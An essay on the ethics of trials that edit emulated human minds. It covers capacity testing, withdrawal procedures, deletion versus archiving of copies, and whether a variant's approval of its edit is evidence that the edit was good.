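Under stopping rules that researchers write in advance, the staff decide when to end a run. A variant also needs a way to leave on its own initiative, because it joined the trial on the understanding that it could. But it would have to decide using the memory and judgment that the edit has altered.

### How doctors assess capacity

In medicine, *decision-making capacity* is a person's ability to make a particular decision. Doctors presume that adults have it and, when in doubt, test it for the decision at hand. A patient with dementia may be able to choose who should speak for her but unable to weigh the risks of a drug trial.

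Most assessments cover four abilities. *Understanding* is grasping the relevant information, and *appreciation* is recognising that it applies to oneself. A patient understands a risk without appreciating it if she can repeat that a drug harms one person in ten but is sure her guardian angel will protect her. *Reasoning* is comparing the options and their consequences, and *expressing a choice* is stating a decision clearly and consistently.

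The best-known test of research volunteers' decision-making capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, or MacCAT-CR. An interviewer describes the study, asks the volunteer questions about it and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. In the version used for *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, thirteen questions worth up to 26 points in total tested understanding. Only eight questions usually cover the other three abilities the test measures. Interviews with children and teenagers took 35 to 60 minutes, according to *because I am something special*.

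*Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* reports that Laura Dunn and colleagues compared 23 such instruments and found the most evidence for the MacCAT-CR and its sister test for medical treatment, the MacCAT-T. In an early study, the designers of these tests interviewed 92 people in hospital with major depression. According to *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, 22 had an impairment in at least one of the three abilities tested, and half of those had trouble with appreciation. About three-quarters showed no impairment, so an interviewer should not rely on a diagnosis, and the staff should not assume that a distressed variant cannot decide.

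The scores alone do not establish whether someone has capacity. The MacCAT-T manual sets no pass mark, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* describes such tools as much more robust than a clinician's unaided opinion, but still dependent on the clinician's appraisal of what the patient says. An interviewer who works for the laboratory could easily give a doubtful answer one point instead of none, so the interviewer should come from outside it.

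An edit may act slowly, so the interviewer would have to repeat the test. If, for illustration, a healthy variant had a 2% chance of failing any one interview because it was tired or bored, its chance of failing at least once in a year of weekly interviews would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. A first failure should therefore pause the trial until a second interviewer has repeated the test.

### What an edit can do to capacity

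A bad memory edit could leave a variant confused or psychotic. Its consent would then lapse, because it could no longer weigh staying in the experiment against leaving, and the MacCAT-CR would probably detect this. The test would be worse at detecting a loss of appreciation in a variant whose memory had improved. Most of its questions test understanding, which requires holding new facts in mind, so an edit that enlarged working memory could raise those scores even if the variant stopped believing that the risks applied to it. Interviewers should therefore report the four abilities separately and compare each score with the variant's score before the edit.

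An edit could also change what a variant wants while leaving all four abilities intact. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications on removing brain and spinal implants, describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose brain stimulator did nothing for her illness but made her much happier. She asked to keep it on. Her wish may have been reasonable, but the device had helped to produce it. An edit might likewise help to produce a variant's wish to continue a trial.

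In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) considers a good person whom someone has brainwashed into doing wrong. Richter holds that she is still autonomous insofar as she acts on her own beliefs and plans, but that she lacks moral autonomy and we would not hold her responsible. The MacCAT-CR, which assesses capacity to consent to research, tests whether somebody can reason from her beliefs and plans, so an emulated mind that an edit had made docile could pass it.

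If the staff can switch an edit off, they could question the variant in both states. Dutch doctors did something similar for a man with Parkinson's disease, who was bedridden without brain stimulation and manic with it. They judged him unable to decide while the stimulation was on, so they turned it off and asked him. He chose to live with the stimulation, in a psychiatric hospital. Richter notes that philosophers disagree about what was at stake. Walter Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy, and Felicitas Kraemer in terms of authenticity, or being true to oneself. If autonomy matters most, the staff should follow the answer a variant gives in the state where it reasons best. If authenticity matters more, a variant that feels most itself with the edit on has some grounds to reject the answer it gives with the edit off.

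An edit might also improve decision-making capacity. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* considers whether brain stimulation could restore the freedom of will that depression takes away. It also describes the opposite risk, since stimulating a region in similar circuits causes hypomania, a mild form of mania, in an estimated 4% of Parkinson's patients who receive it. A variant with better judgment than the copy that agreed to the trial might decide that the agreement was a mistake. Someone with only the original's abilities would then be poorly placed to overrule the variant.

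### Who could decide for a variant

Before the edit, the copy could write a directive like those in which patients refuse future treatment. It might tell the staff to end the trial if it no longer recognised its sister. This works for harms the copy foresaw, but not when the variant is content in a state the copy dreaded. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered such a conflict in the case of Margo, a woman with dementia who enjoyed her days. He argued that if she had refused in advance to be treated for any other illness, doctors should respect the refusal. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the woman in front of the doctors has interests of her own. Her objection is stronger for a variant, because the variant may not be the person who wrote the directive. So a directive can justify ending the trial, but it is a poor reason to reverse the edit if the variant wants to keep it.

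The copy might go further and promise that the staff may ignore its later objections. Psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and disregard his pleas. Dutch law allows some psychiatric patients to make such contracts. They suit someone with bipolar disorder who knows from earlier episodes that she will refuse treatment, that it works and that she will be glad of it afterwards. A copy facing an untested edit has no such knowledge because it has never been in the edited state, and the trial is mainly for other people's benefit. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should also respect the dissent of people who cannot consent, so even a confused variant's objection should end its participation. A copy could more defensibly agree that the staff should pause it if it became euphoric, even if it then wanted to go on.

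A human guardian could decide for a variant that had lost capacity, as relatives do for patients. The guardian would have to choose what the variant would have chosen, and relatives are not very good at this. A 2006 review of 16 studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. A variant's guardian would be guessing the wishes of someone in a state that no human had experienced.

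The guardian might also be too close to the laboratory. Chomanski argues that competing institutions are more likely to protect emulations than a single central one. He adds that depending on several parties can reduce vulnerability if they oppose one another, because one is more likely to help when another refuses. The copy should therefore choose its guardian from several organisations before the edit, and might do well to choose one that campaigns against such trials.

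The unedited control seems better able than any human to speak for the variant. It shares all the variant's memories from before the branching, including doubts that neither has told anyone, and it can run at the same speed. If the staff asked it on the first day what the variant would want, its answer should be right well over 68% of the time.

But the control can only imagine how it would feel in the variant's place, and the two may come to want different things as the edit takes effect. The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* mentions a woman who became impulsive after brain surgery, and whose family told her they grieved for the old her. The control could likewise grieve for the variant's old self and ask the staff to restore it, even if the variant preferred the new one. It might also hope to receive the edit itself if the trial succeeded, or feel guilty that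 the draw had spared it.

The staff could measure how well the control can still speak for the variant. Each week, while the variant has capacity, they could ask it a hundred yes-or-no questions about what it wants and ask the control to predict the answers. Suppose the control gets 95 right in the first week and 60 in the tenth. Guessing would get about 50 right, so by then the control would know little about what the variant wants, and its authority should lapse. Consulting ten unedited copies instead of one would hardly help, since they would all misunderstand the variant in the same ways. If an edit suddenly destroyed the variant's ability to answer, the last score would overstate how well the control understood the variant after the edit.

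The unedited control can speak for the person who agreed to the trial, but it can speak for the edited variant only while the two still think alike. An objection from the control or the guardian, or the terms of the advance directive, should be enough to stop the trial, but none of these should count as consent to continue it.

### An implant that its user wanted to keep

Some participants want the trial to end but want to keep the intervention. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. Surgeons laid a strip of 16 electrodes on her brain, and a portable unit warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure, giving her time to take a drug. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, she had averaged three seizures a month before the two-year trial and had none during it.

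Then the company ran out of money. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was ready to take out a second mortgage, but surgeons removed it in 2013. Her seizures returned. She had said of herself and the device, "We became one," and years later she still felt that she had lost a part of herself.

The Miami Herald reports that the company forced her to give up the implant, whereas Vooijs and colleagues write that she was reluctant but ultimately consented. Both accounts can be true, because she had no other option by the time she agreed. A variant would be in the same position if it agreed to have its edit removed because the laboratory would fund no alternative.

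The ethicists who studied the case, including Frederic Gilbert and Marcello Ienca, suggested that the implant had created a new person. They argued that the woman's consent before surgery could not cover the removal, so the person she had become had to consent as well. The evidence for a new person is thin, since it comes mainly from what Leggett said about herself, and Vooijs and colleagues point out that studies of this kind lacked thorough psychological assessments before implantation. But removal required her consent even if she was the same person, because a surgeon needs consent for any operation, and agreeing to an implant does not cover taking it out. The claim that a new person is created is more plausible for a memory edit, which changes how the variant thinks, whereas Leggett's device gave her warnings.

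There was a practical case for removing the implant. Its battery lasted only three years, and the company would not have been there to help if a lead had broken or the wound had become infected. A laboratory that wanted to remove its edit could not make the same case. The edit is a change to software that has to run anyway to keep the variant alive, so leaving it in place requires nothing extra.

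Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated her device. Its warning light flashed constantly because it was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and felt that nobody at the company took her complaints seriously. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she was enormously relieved when the device was removed. A rule that left every device in place would have helped Leggett but denied Galvin this relief.

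### What withdrawal could mean

In the mildest form of withdrawal, the staff stop taking measurements. That would satisfy a variant that was bored with memory tests, but it would not have helped Galvin. A paused variant feels no distress but cannot do anything, so a pause only gives other people time to work out what it wants.

If the variant wants the edit removed, the staff could reverse the change and leave the rest of its brain alone, but this may not restore its earlier abilities. Suppose an edit to the simple memory circuit raises its feedback strength *w* from 0.90 to 0.96, so that activity takes 2.5 seconds to fade instead of one. Over the following months, the variant's brain partly compensates by weakening other connections, which lowers *w* by 0.04. If the staff then subtract the 0.06 they added, *w* falls to 0.86 and the fading time to 0.7 seconds. The variant's memory is now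 worse than before the trial, at least until its brain readjusts.

Parkinson's patients can get much worse when doctors remove a brain stimulator. Vooijs and colleagues cite a few who had severe crises and nearly died in intensive care. Staff should therefore reverse an edit to an emulated mind gradually and stop if the mind deteriorates.

A rollback would avoid these effects, but it would erase everything the variant had experienced since the edit. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive the erasure of her memory. If the variant had lived with the edit for an hour, a rollback would be like forgetting an evening. But if it had lived with the edit for ten subjective years, made friends and changed its mind about its work, the person who asked to leave would arguably be gone. The restored copy would also match the control as it was ten years earlier, so it is hard to see what the variant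 would have gained by asking to leave.

Surgeons face a related conflict when a patient demands the removal of an implant and removing it would harm her. *The ethics of explantation* describes removal as both an intervention and the end of one, so the patient's right to end her treatment can conflict with the surgeon's duty not to harm her. Removing a total artificial heart at the patient's request, for example, would be tantamount to killing her. A rollback after ten years is closer to removing the heart than to switching off a hearing device. The staff should find out whether the variant would accept something less drastic, and whether it understands that it will not be there afterwards to enjoy the result.

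Finally, the variant could keep the edit and live outside the trial, as Leggett wanted to. Vooijs and colleagues report the objection that a duty to provide lifelong care could make some research too expensive. The objection is serious, because one emulation would cost an estimated 175 million dollars or more a year. But the laboratory knows the cost before it starts any variants, and it can start fewer.

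### Requests that wait for years

A variant running at 1,000 times human speed waits about 2.7 subjective years if staff take one day to answer its request.

| Time until the staff answer | Wait at 100 times human speed | Wait at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| One hour | 4.2 days | 42 days |
| One day | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| A weekend (62 hours) | 8.5 months | 7.1 years |

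A variant that waited for subjective years might give up asking to withdraw, and staff returning on Monday could mistake its silence for a change of mind.

A program could avoid the wait by pausing the variant as soon as it asks to leave. The variant experiences no time while paused, so the program can act on any doubtful sign. It would still miss a variant that could no longer speak or start an action. Requiring the variant's agreement to continue is safer. If the program asked every four waking hours whether the variant wanted to go on, at 1,000 times human speed it would be asking about every 14 seconds by the laboratory's clock. It would pause the variant if the answer was unclear or there was no answer. However, a variant might say yes out of habit, as people do when they accept the terms of a website.

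Proper capacity interviews would guard against that, but the staff would have to slow the variant to normal human speed. At 1,000 times that speed, it would wait more than half an hour whenever the interviewer paused for two seconds between sentences. The staff would also have to slow any companions, who would otherwise live through six weeks during a one-hour interview.

These interviews limit how much time the laboratory can save. If the variant spends one hour of each subjective week in an interview at normal human speed and the other 167 hours running 1,000 times faster, the week takes the laboratory about 70 minutes. The average speed is then about 144 times human speed, and no computer could raise it above 168. An emulated interviewer could work at the variant's speed, but the laboratory would have to run that interviewer too, and would control it in the same way as the variant.

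### A withdrawal procedure for the memory trials

The laboratory could adopt the following procedure for a variant that had agreed to a single edit.

1. Before the branching, the copy writes a directive and chooses a guardian from outside the laboratory. It also says whether it would want to keep the edit if it could no longer decide. An independent interviewer assesses its capacity several times, to learn how much its scores vary without any edit.
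2. The staff run the variant at normal speed for the first subjective month. After that they may run it faster, but they slow it down every subjective week for another interview. A program asks every four waking hours whether it wants to continue.
3. The variant can leave by saying so or making an agreed gesture, and it need not give a reason or show that it has capacity. A program then pauses it. The guardian, the directive or the control can trigger the same pause, and so can a failed interview.
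4. Within a day, the staff restart the variant at normal speed in its simulated home, with the guardian present. If a single failed interview caused the pause, a second interviewer sees the variant after it has rested, and the trial may resume if the variant passes and still wants to take part. In every other case the trial is over for that variant, and nobody tries to persuade it to return.
5. The interviewer tests its capacity again, this time for the choice between keeping the edit and losing it. If it can decide, the staff do as it asks, after explaining what a reversal might do to its memory and what a rollback would erase.
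6. If it cannot decide, the guardian does, using the directive and the control's advice. The guardian may have the staff relieve distress and reverse the edit in small steps, and has to ask the variant again after each step, in case its capacity returns. The guardian may not order a rollback while the variant objects.
7. Money that the trustee already holds pays for the variant's upkeep, whichever version of itself it chooses to be. The laboratory gives up any right to charge for the edit or to take it back.

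## Pausing, archiving and deleting copies

A trustee might be able to support one variant that has left a trial, but the laboratory that tested 200 edits would start 300 copies in its staged trial, or 2,000 if it gave every edit ten copies. If it owed each copy another 50 subjective years, it would have to run them for a total of 15,000 years after the staged trial or 100,000 years after the larger one. Running one emulation for a year costs at least an estimated 175 million dollars, so the totals would be at least about 2.6 trillion and 17.5 trillion dollars. No laboratory could pay that, so unless computing became far cheaper, the staff would stop most of the copies. How much this would harm the copies depends on how the staff stop them and on why death is bad.

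### What each option takes away

The staff could keep a copy running, pause it briefly or roll it back. They could also *archive* it, which means stopping it and saving its full state so that somebody could restart it later. *Deleting* a copy erases its state, so nobody could restart it.

Philosophers disagree about why death is bad for the person who dies. On the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, death is bad because it takes away the good life the person would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad point out that deletion could then be much worse for their fictional emulation Emma than a typical death is for a human, because software need not age and she might have lived indefinitely. But on the same account, a variant whose edit had left it in permanent misery would lose nothing by being deleted. Other philosophers emphasise that death frustrates a person's wishes,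 such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. Still others hold that each person is irreplaceable, so her death is a loss even if somebody else finishes the book.

| Option | Lost future | Frustrated wishes | Ended individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | None, if conditions are decent | Few, if the copy is free to pursue them | No |
| Pause for a day | None, only a delay | Perhaps a missed appointment | No |
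| Archive | All of it, unless somebody restarts the copy | Those that cannot wait, such as seeing a parent again | Only if nobody restarts it |
| Roll back | Little, if the restored copy's future counts as the same one | Those formed since the saved state | Disputed |
| Delete | All of it | All except those that a twin can fulfil | Yes, unless a twin counts as the same person |

Sandberg told Live Science that death always irreversibly stops experience and identity, and may also involve suffering. He thinks emulations could have "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad. For example, an emulation might risk its life, be destroyed and restart from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup.

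### When a twin survives

Suppose staff branch an emulation at 9 a.m., edit one branch and delete it at 5 p.m., while the unedited twin keeps running. One could think this a minor loss, because the twin has all the volunteer's memories, plans and affections up to 9 a.m. and only eight hours are lost. Similarly, patients sedated with midazolam often talk to their doctors during a procedure and remember none of it afterwards, and hardly anyone thinks that somebody has died.

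Bradley and Saad, by contrast, count the deleted copies of Emma as distinct persons, because deletion, unlike memory erasure, leaves no remnant of them. Unlike the sedated patient, the variant never wakes up. If the staff told the variant at half past four that it was about to be deleted, its twin would not feel its fear, and the twin's survival might comfort it no more than a sister's would.

A rollback deletes the running copy and restarts from a saved state, so anyone who thinks that deletion kills the variant has to decide whether rollback does too. Suppose the staff delete the variant at five and start a new copy from the nine o'clock state a minute later. If a twin started at nine from the same state could not be the variant, it is hard to see how a copy started at 5.01 could be. The new copy would take over the variant's home and money, but those do not seem to settle who it is. A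 laboratory should therefore ask for the same consent before a rollback as before it deletes a copy with a surviving twin.

### How the loss grows

The view that deletion is minor becomes less plausible as the copies grow apart. One way to represent this is to say that deletion costs the copy

*F*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)),

where *F* is the future it would have had, *t* is its subjective time since copying, and *T* sets how quickly the twins diverge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is 50 years and *T* is 10 years. Deleting a copy after one day then costs the equivalent of five days of life. After one year the cost is nearly five years, and after ten years it is almost 32.

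If the laboratory deleted every copy as soon as its run ended, the total loss would be about 25 years for the staged trial and 820 years for the other. If each copy is a separate person from the start, the losses would be the full 15,000 and 100,000 years. Even if the laboratory gave the separate-person view only a 10% chance of being right, the expected loss from the staged trial would be about 1,500 years.

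The formula assumes that twins diverge gradually, but an edit can make them differ at once. A fast variant left running over a weekend could live through months, so deleting it on Monday would be far more serious than deleting it on Friday. Staff who cannot decide what to do with a copy should pause it while they think.

### Whether duplicate lives add value

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks how much value there is in creating the same life more than once. He imagines that doctors can scan terminally ill 21-year-olds and give them good emulated lives, sealed off from the rest of the world. The doctors could emulate *N* different people, or one of them, Alice, *N* times with identical surroundings and identical random events. If each life has value *V* and values add up, both plans are worth *NV*. Emulating Alice would be cheaper because it needs only one scan.

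Kent finds it hard to believe that the two plans are equally good. The weaker intuition, which he calls replication inferiority, is that *N* identical lives are worth less than *N* different ones. The stronger, replication futility, is that *N* identical lives are worth no more than one such life. He says he might be glad to learn that he would live an extra year as an emulation, but his gratitude would be muted at best if he also learned that other emulations would repeat the year exactly. People value each further orange less because they grow tired of oranges, but that reason does not apply to copies, since nobody meets the eleventh Alice and she does not remember the other ten. Kent also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice many lives and everyone else none.

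He then supposes that the copies differ slightly, for instance that a spot in one Alice's field of vision is briefly the wrong shade. Such a small difference could hardly change the value of her life, so if replication futility holds for identical lives, it should nearly hold for very similar ones.

The argument that deleting the eleventh Alice loses nothing, because she adds nothing, does little to justify deleting variants in a trial of edits. Kent's glitches have no lasting effects, but a variant's edit and its weeks in the laboratory do. His thought experiment also concerns which lives are worth creating, and someone who already exists may have a claim to go on living that a merely possible person lacks. Kent urges caution about applying the idea to present-day people. He thinks any sensible measure might treat their lives as infinitely different, and he warns that talk of similar lives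 could become a coded way to dehumanise groups. A company that would save trillions of dollars by judging its copies interchangeable should be at least as careful.

Bostrom holds that identical runs produce separate experiences, partly because of what the alternative would imply about pain. If identical brains shared a single experience, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, and torturing someone would cause no extra pain if an exact duplicate of her tortured brain already existed. In an infinite universe, one probably does exist, so nobody could ever cause any pain. A similar objection applies to the claim that deleting a copy is excusable if a near-identical copy survives. In an infinite universe, every murder victim would have a near-identical double who lived on, so murder would be excusable too. A defender can reply that the survivor must share the victim's past, as a twin branched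 from the same saved state does and a distant double does not. This reply works for a copy deleted a few hours after branching, but not for one deleted years after.

Kent doubts that there is a sharp line between one run and several, since one could think of every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side. Bostrom answers that the halves become separate minds when somebody insulates them, so that each could respond to different inputs. By this test, a laboratory that runs an emulation on two machines at once to catch hardware faults would make any suffering happen twice, even though the two runs would never diverge. Switching one machine off would end a stream of experience without losing any memories, which makes it the easiest to accept of the deletions considered here.

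### Damaged emulations

Many copies would have something wrong with them at the end of a trial. In the staged example, 206 of the 300 suffer distress. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might be ethically forbidden to switch off a brain-damaged emulation. In his 2014 paper, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if doctors may not "pull the plug" on a human in the same condition, nobody may do it to the emulation. Laboratories could then end up with many "patients" that need significant resources, do nothing to improve the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

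In many countries doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who is permanently unconscious, and a laboratory could treat a permanently unconscious variant the same way. But most failed variants would be awake, and doctors are not allowed to stop feeding a confused patient to save money. If Sandberg's comparison holds, the laboratory owes the awake variants care, no matter how many it has started.

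Emulations have better prospects of repair than hospital patients, because the staff know exactly what they changed. The staff can also stop a variant without destroying it. Sandberg is unsure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version. That depends on whether they repair the stored variant, which would help it, or make a healthier emulation from the original scan, which would help somebody else and leave the variant in storage.

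Bradley and Saad think Emma's developer could best defend deleting her by claiming that the other harms it had done her made continued existence worse for her than destruction. They add that this defence doesn't help a developer that must also justify those harms. The defence is also weaker for a laboratory that can archive its copies, since an archived variant feels nothing. Mercy is therefore a reason to stop running a suffering variant but not, by itself, to delete it. The main exception is the risk that somebody will steal the archived state and run it. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping, and a variant might reasonably prefer deletion to that risk.

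### Archives that nobody has promised to open

Archiving would be so cheap that a laboratory could use it to avoid the ethical question of deletion. If storing one copy cost 10,000 dollars a year, storing all 300 would cost three million dollars a year, compared with more than 52 billion to run them. The laboratory could archive every copy, say truthfully that it had deleted none, and never restart any of them.

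A copy in an archive that nobody will open is already dead by a standard that many doctors apply to organ donors. When a patient is to donate organs after her heart stops, doctors commonly wait two to five minutes and then declare her dead. They might sometimes have been able to restart her heart, but everyone has agreed not to try. Doctors who defend the practice say that the loss of circulation only has to be permanent, meaning that nobody will reverse it, rather than irreversible, meaning that nobody could.

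Usually, though, nobody knows whether an archive will be opened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody restarts the copy and a 2% chance that a bankruptcy, a fault or a careless clean-up destroys it. The chance that it ever wakes is then 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5%. If a contract required a restart after 20 years, the chance would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Most of the copy's chance of waking would therefore come from the binding promise, and the trustee should hold the contract.

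Instead of setting a fixed date, the contract could order a restart when the price of computing has fallen by a factor of a thousand, at which point 15,000 years of care would cost about 2.6 billion dollars. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that the makers of early AI systems could preserve the systems' states and compensate them later, when it is safe to do so. If prices halved every three years, the wait would be about 30 years, and if each copy had a 2% risk of being lost each year, nearly half would be lost in that time. Keeping each state in two independent archives, and promptly replacing either one if it failed, would save almost all of them, but each copy could then be stolen from either archive.

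Bradley and Saad argue that saving Emma at key moments at best reduces wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation. They also ask when to make the backups and what would stop people from eventually destroying them. Their first objection seems too strong, because a saved state has no experiences until somebody runs it. If the staff saved every copy in the staged trial once a day, they would have 1,820 states but still only 300 copies to restart. They could restart each copy from its final state and use the earlier ones only to help repair it. The question about eventual destruction is harder. Anyone who promises to restart a copy must still decide how long to run it, and unless somebody pays for the rest of its life, archiving only postpones that decision.

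### Agreeing to deletion in advance

The laboratory's task would be much easier if the copy agreed, before the branching, that the staff could delete the edited branch after 30 days. Sandberg goes further and leaves open whether an emulation could rightly volunteer for a painful and even lethal experiment, expecting a backup to replace it. He notes that opinions about acceptable risk in research have changed over time. But the backup would not undo the pain, and the branch about to die might no longer agree.

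Dutch law allows doctors to end the life of a patient with advanced dementia based on her earlier written request, but only if she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A healthy variant that wants to live doesn't meet that condition, and archiving could relieve one that is suffering. An advance agreement should therefore not permit staff to delete a variant that objects. It could permit them to archive the variant if the copy also chose the terms for restarting it, and it could guide the guardian of a variant that can no longer decide for itself.

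A variant that still has the capacity to decide could agree to deletion when the time comes. If it has lived separately for one day and its twin is alive and well, this would be rather like agreeing to forget a day. After several years it would be closer to suicide, and the staff should first ask why the variant does not want to be archived. If it answers that the laboratory will never restart it, the laboratory should change the contract instead of accepting the consent.

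An edit could also make a variant agree to its own deletion. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza invented. Its makers have given it a deep desire to plunge into the Sun and send back data, and it joyfully agrees to do so. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making the probe would be wrong if the mission were trivial, because the probe would then lack self-respect. Deleting a variant that had been edited to be indifferent to deletion would frustrate no wish, but the variant would still lose its future. A memory edit might cause the same indifference by accident, since damage to the brain's dopamine systems can leave people apathetic. Before acting on a variant's consent, the staff should therefore check what it said about deletion before the edit and ask its unedited twin whether it would consent.

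## Whether a variant's approval shows that an edit was good

Many variants would say they were glad of an edit whether or not it had done them good. A variant that welcomes its own deletion is an extreme case. *Post hoc endorsement* is a variant's approval of an edit after receiving it. A laboratory would be tempted to rely on such approval, because a happy variant is good publicity and asking takes little effort.

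The laboratory might use a variant's approval to support two different claims. The first is that the approval is evidence that the edit was good, just as a patient's report that her knee has stopped hurting is evidence that the operation worked. The second is that the approval makes the edit permissible, so the laboratory cannot have wronged anyone who is glad of what it did.

### An edit that produces its own approval

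Unlike a knee operation, an edit to a brain may change the judgment that staff rely on when they ask the variant whether the edit was good. An edit that raises dopamine might make a variant cheerful about everything, and so lead it to approve of the edit too.

An edit could also stop a variant from noticing what it has lost. In a 2003 study, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to six hours or less in bed a night for two weeks. Their attention and working memory kept getting worse, reaching the level of people who had gone a night or two without sleep, but the volunteers rated themselves as only slightly sleepy.

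The edit could also change the standards by which the variant judges. In Bradley and Saad's story, the developer adjusts Emma until she holds her values deeply and they feel authentic to her. A developer might therefore be able to manufacture a sincere sense of being oneself.

In this invented example, one edit in five is good, meaning that it leaves the variant better off in the ways the copy had reason to care about before the edit. Variants approve of 95% of good edits and 90% of bad ones, while outside judges approve of 80% of good edits and 20% of bad ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 edits.

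| Who approves | Good edits (200) | Bad edits (800) | Chance that an approved edit is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variants | 190 | 720 | 190/910, or 21% |
| The outside judges | 160 | 160 | 160/320, or 50% |

The variant's approval raises the probability that the edit was good from 20% to 21%, and the judges' approval raises it to 50%. The variants are more likely than the judges to approve of a good edit, but their approval is weak evidence because they also approve of nearly all the bad edits.

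A complaint is stronger evidence than approval. Variants would complain after 10 of the good edits and 80 of the bad ones, so a complaint lowers the probability that an edit was good from 20% to about 11%. Bostrom and Shulman propose designing and treating AI systems so that they are likely to approve of having been created. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a mind's regret at having been created is a strong warning, but a laboratory could meet it and still have done harm.

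Asking more variants would not help much. Even if ten variants with the same edit gave independent answers and all approved, the probability would rise only to 30%. The answers would not be independent, because the same edit would be acting on copies of the same brain.

Approval could even count against an edit. If the worst edits caused euphoria, so that variants approved of 99% of bad edits and 95% of good ones, approval would lower the probability that an edit was good from 20% to 19%. A laboratory might gradually and unintentionally cause this by revising its edits until the variants stopped complaining.

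### When the variant is right to be glad

In the cases so far, the variant is mistaken or too easily pleased. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a subtler problem, in which someone is reasonably glad of a choice she should not have made.

The philosopher Harman begins with an evening when she must choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and she takes this as a good reason to think she should work. Her gladness is a reliable sign here because she would be glad for the same reason that working is the right choice, which is that things will go better if she works. A drug that made her cheerfully approve of terrible decisions would break this link, and the approval it produced would not persuade anyone to take it.

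Harman's harder case is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited. That later preference would be neither deluded nor unreasonable. Harman argues that she should still wait because her life would go much better if she did, and because at fourteen she does not love a child who doesn't exist.

The case is a counterexample to a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, if you can foresee that you will reasonably prefer something, and you will be no worse placed to judge it then, you should prefer it now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible, since beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a matter stays the same. But people come to love different things, and this changes what it is reasonable for them to prefer.

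A variant that has lived with its edit for five subjective years would be in a similar position. It would have friends it made since the edit, and perhaps work it could not have done without it. It could pass every test of capacity and still be glad of the edit mainly because it is attached to the life that followed. Its unedited twin would probably be just as glad not to have been edited. Harman makes the same point about the girl, who will be glad she waited if she has a different child at 25.

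The staff also cannot settle the matter by asking which twin is *more* glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off, but if Mary had the child, she could not bear the thought of its not existing. If she did not have it, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent.

Harman gives a partial list of facts that should stop someone from relying on future gladness. The gladness might be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It might come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. All of these could apply to a variant, and an edit that changes character makes the last one very likely.

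Harman's argument is weaker for changes of character that don't involve a loved one. She considers joining the army reserves in peacetime, knowing that she would become tougher and more respectful of authority and would come to value both traits. She thinks it would be bad reasoning to join on those grounds too, though she admits that the fault is less obvious. Most people agree about which life would be better in the teenager's case, but they disagree about whether toughness is better than a tendency to challenge authority. It is therefore unclear why the values she held before the change should take priority. Edits meant to make an emulated person more trustworthy would often raise the same problem.

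The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related doubt about relying on other people's approval. In *The Transformative Experience*, she asks her audience to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All their friends have already done it and call it the best thing ever. In the version on Oxford University Press's blog, the friends add that they cannot explain it to a mere human. Paul calls the experience transformative because nobody can know what it is like without having it, and it may change what the person values.

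A copy could get better testimony than that, because the variant shares its memories and its way of describing things. If the variant is happy, the copy can be fairly sure that it would be happy too. But it would be happy by the standards of someone who had received the edit. The friends in Paul's example may all be telling the truth, but their testimony shouldn't reassure a person who would hate to become a creature that enjoys blood.

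### Better witnesses

The staff could ask someone whose standards the edit has not changed whether the edit was good. The obvious choice is the unedited copy, which could watch recordings of the variant's life, talk to the variant and then say whether it would want the same for itself. The copy would notice losses that the variant no longer cared about, such as a dropped friendship or a lost sense of humour.

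However, the unedited copy would know the edited life only from the outside, which is the difficulty Paul describes. It would also judge by its old values, which may be wrong. If the original despised foreigners and the edit removed the prejudice, the unedited copy might be disgusted to see the variant marry a foreigner. Giving it a veto would block such improvements. Its verdict is most useful for edits meant to leave values alone, like the memory edits, because any change that upsets it is then a sign that the edit did more than the staff intended.

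A variant whose edit had been reversed could compare life with and without the edit. John Stuart Mill thought that we should rank two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both, and such a variant would come closer to meeting this condition than anyone else could. The staff would have to reverse the edit but keep the variant's memories, since a full rollback would erase its memories of living with the edit, which it needs to make the comparison.

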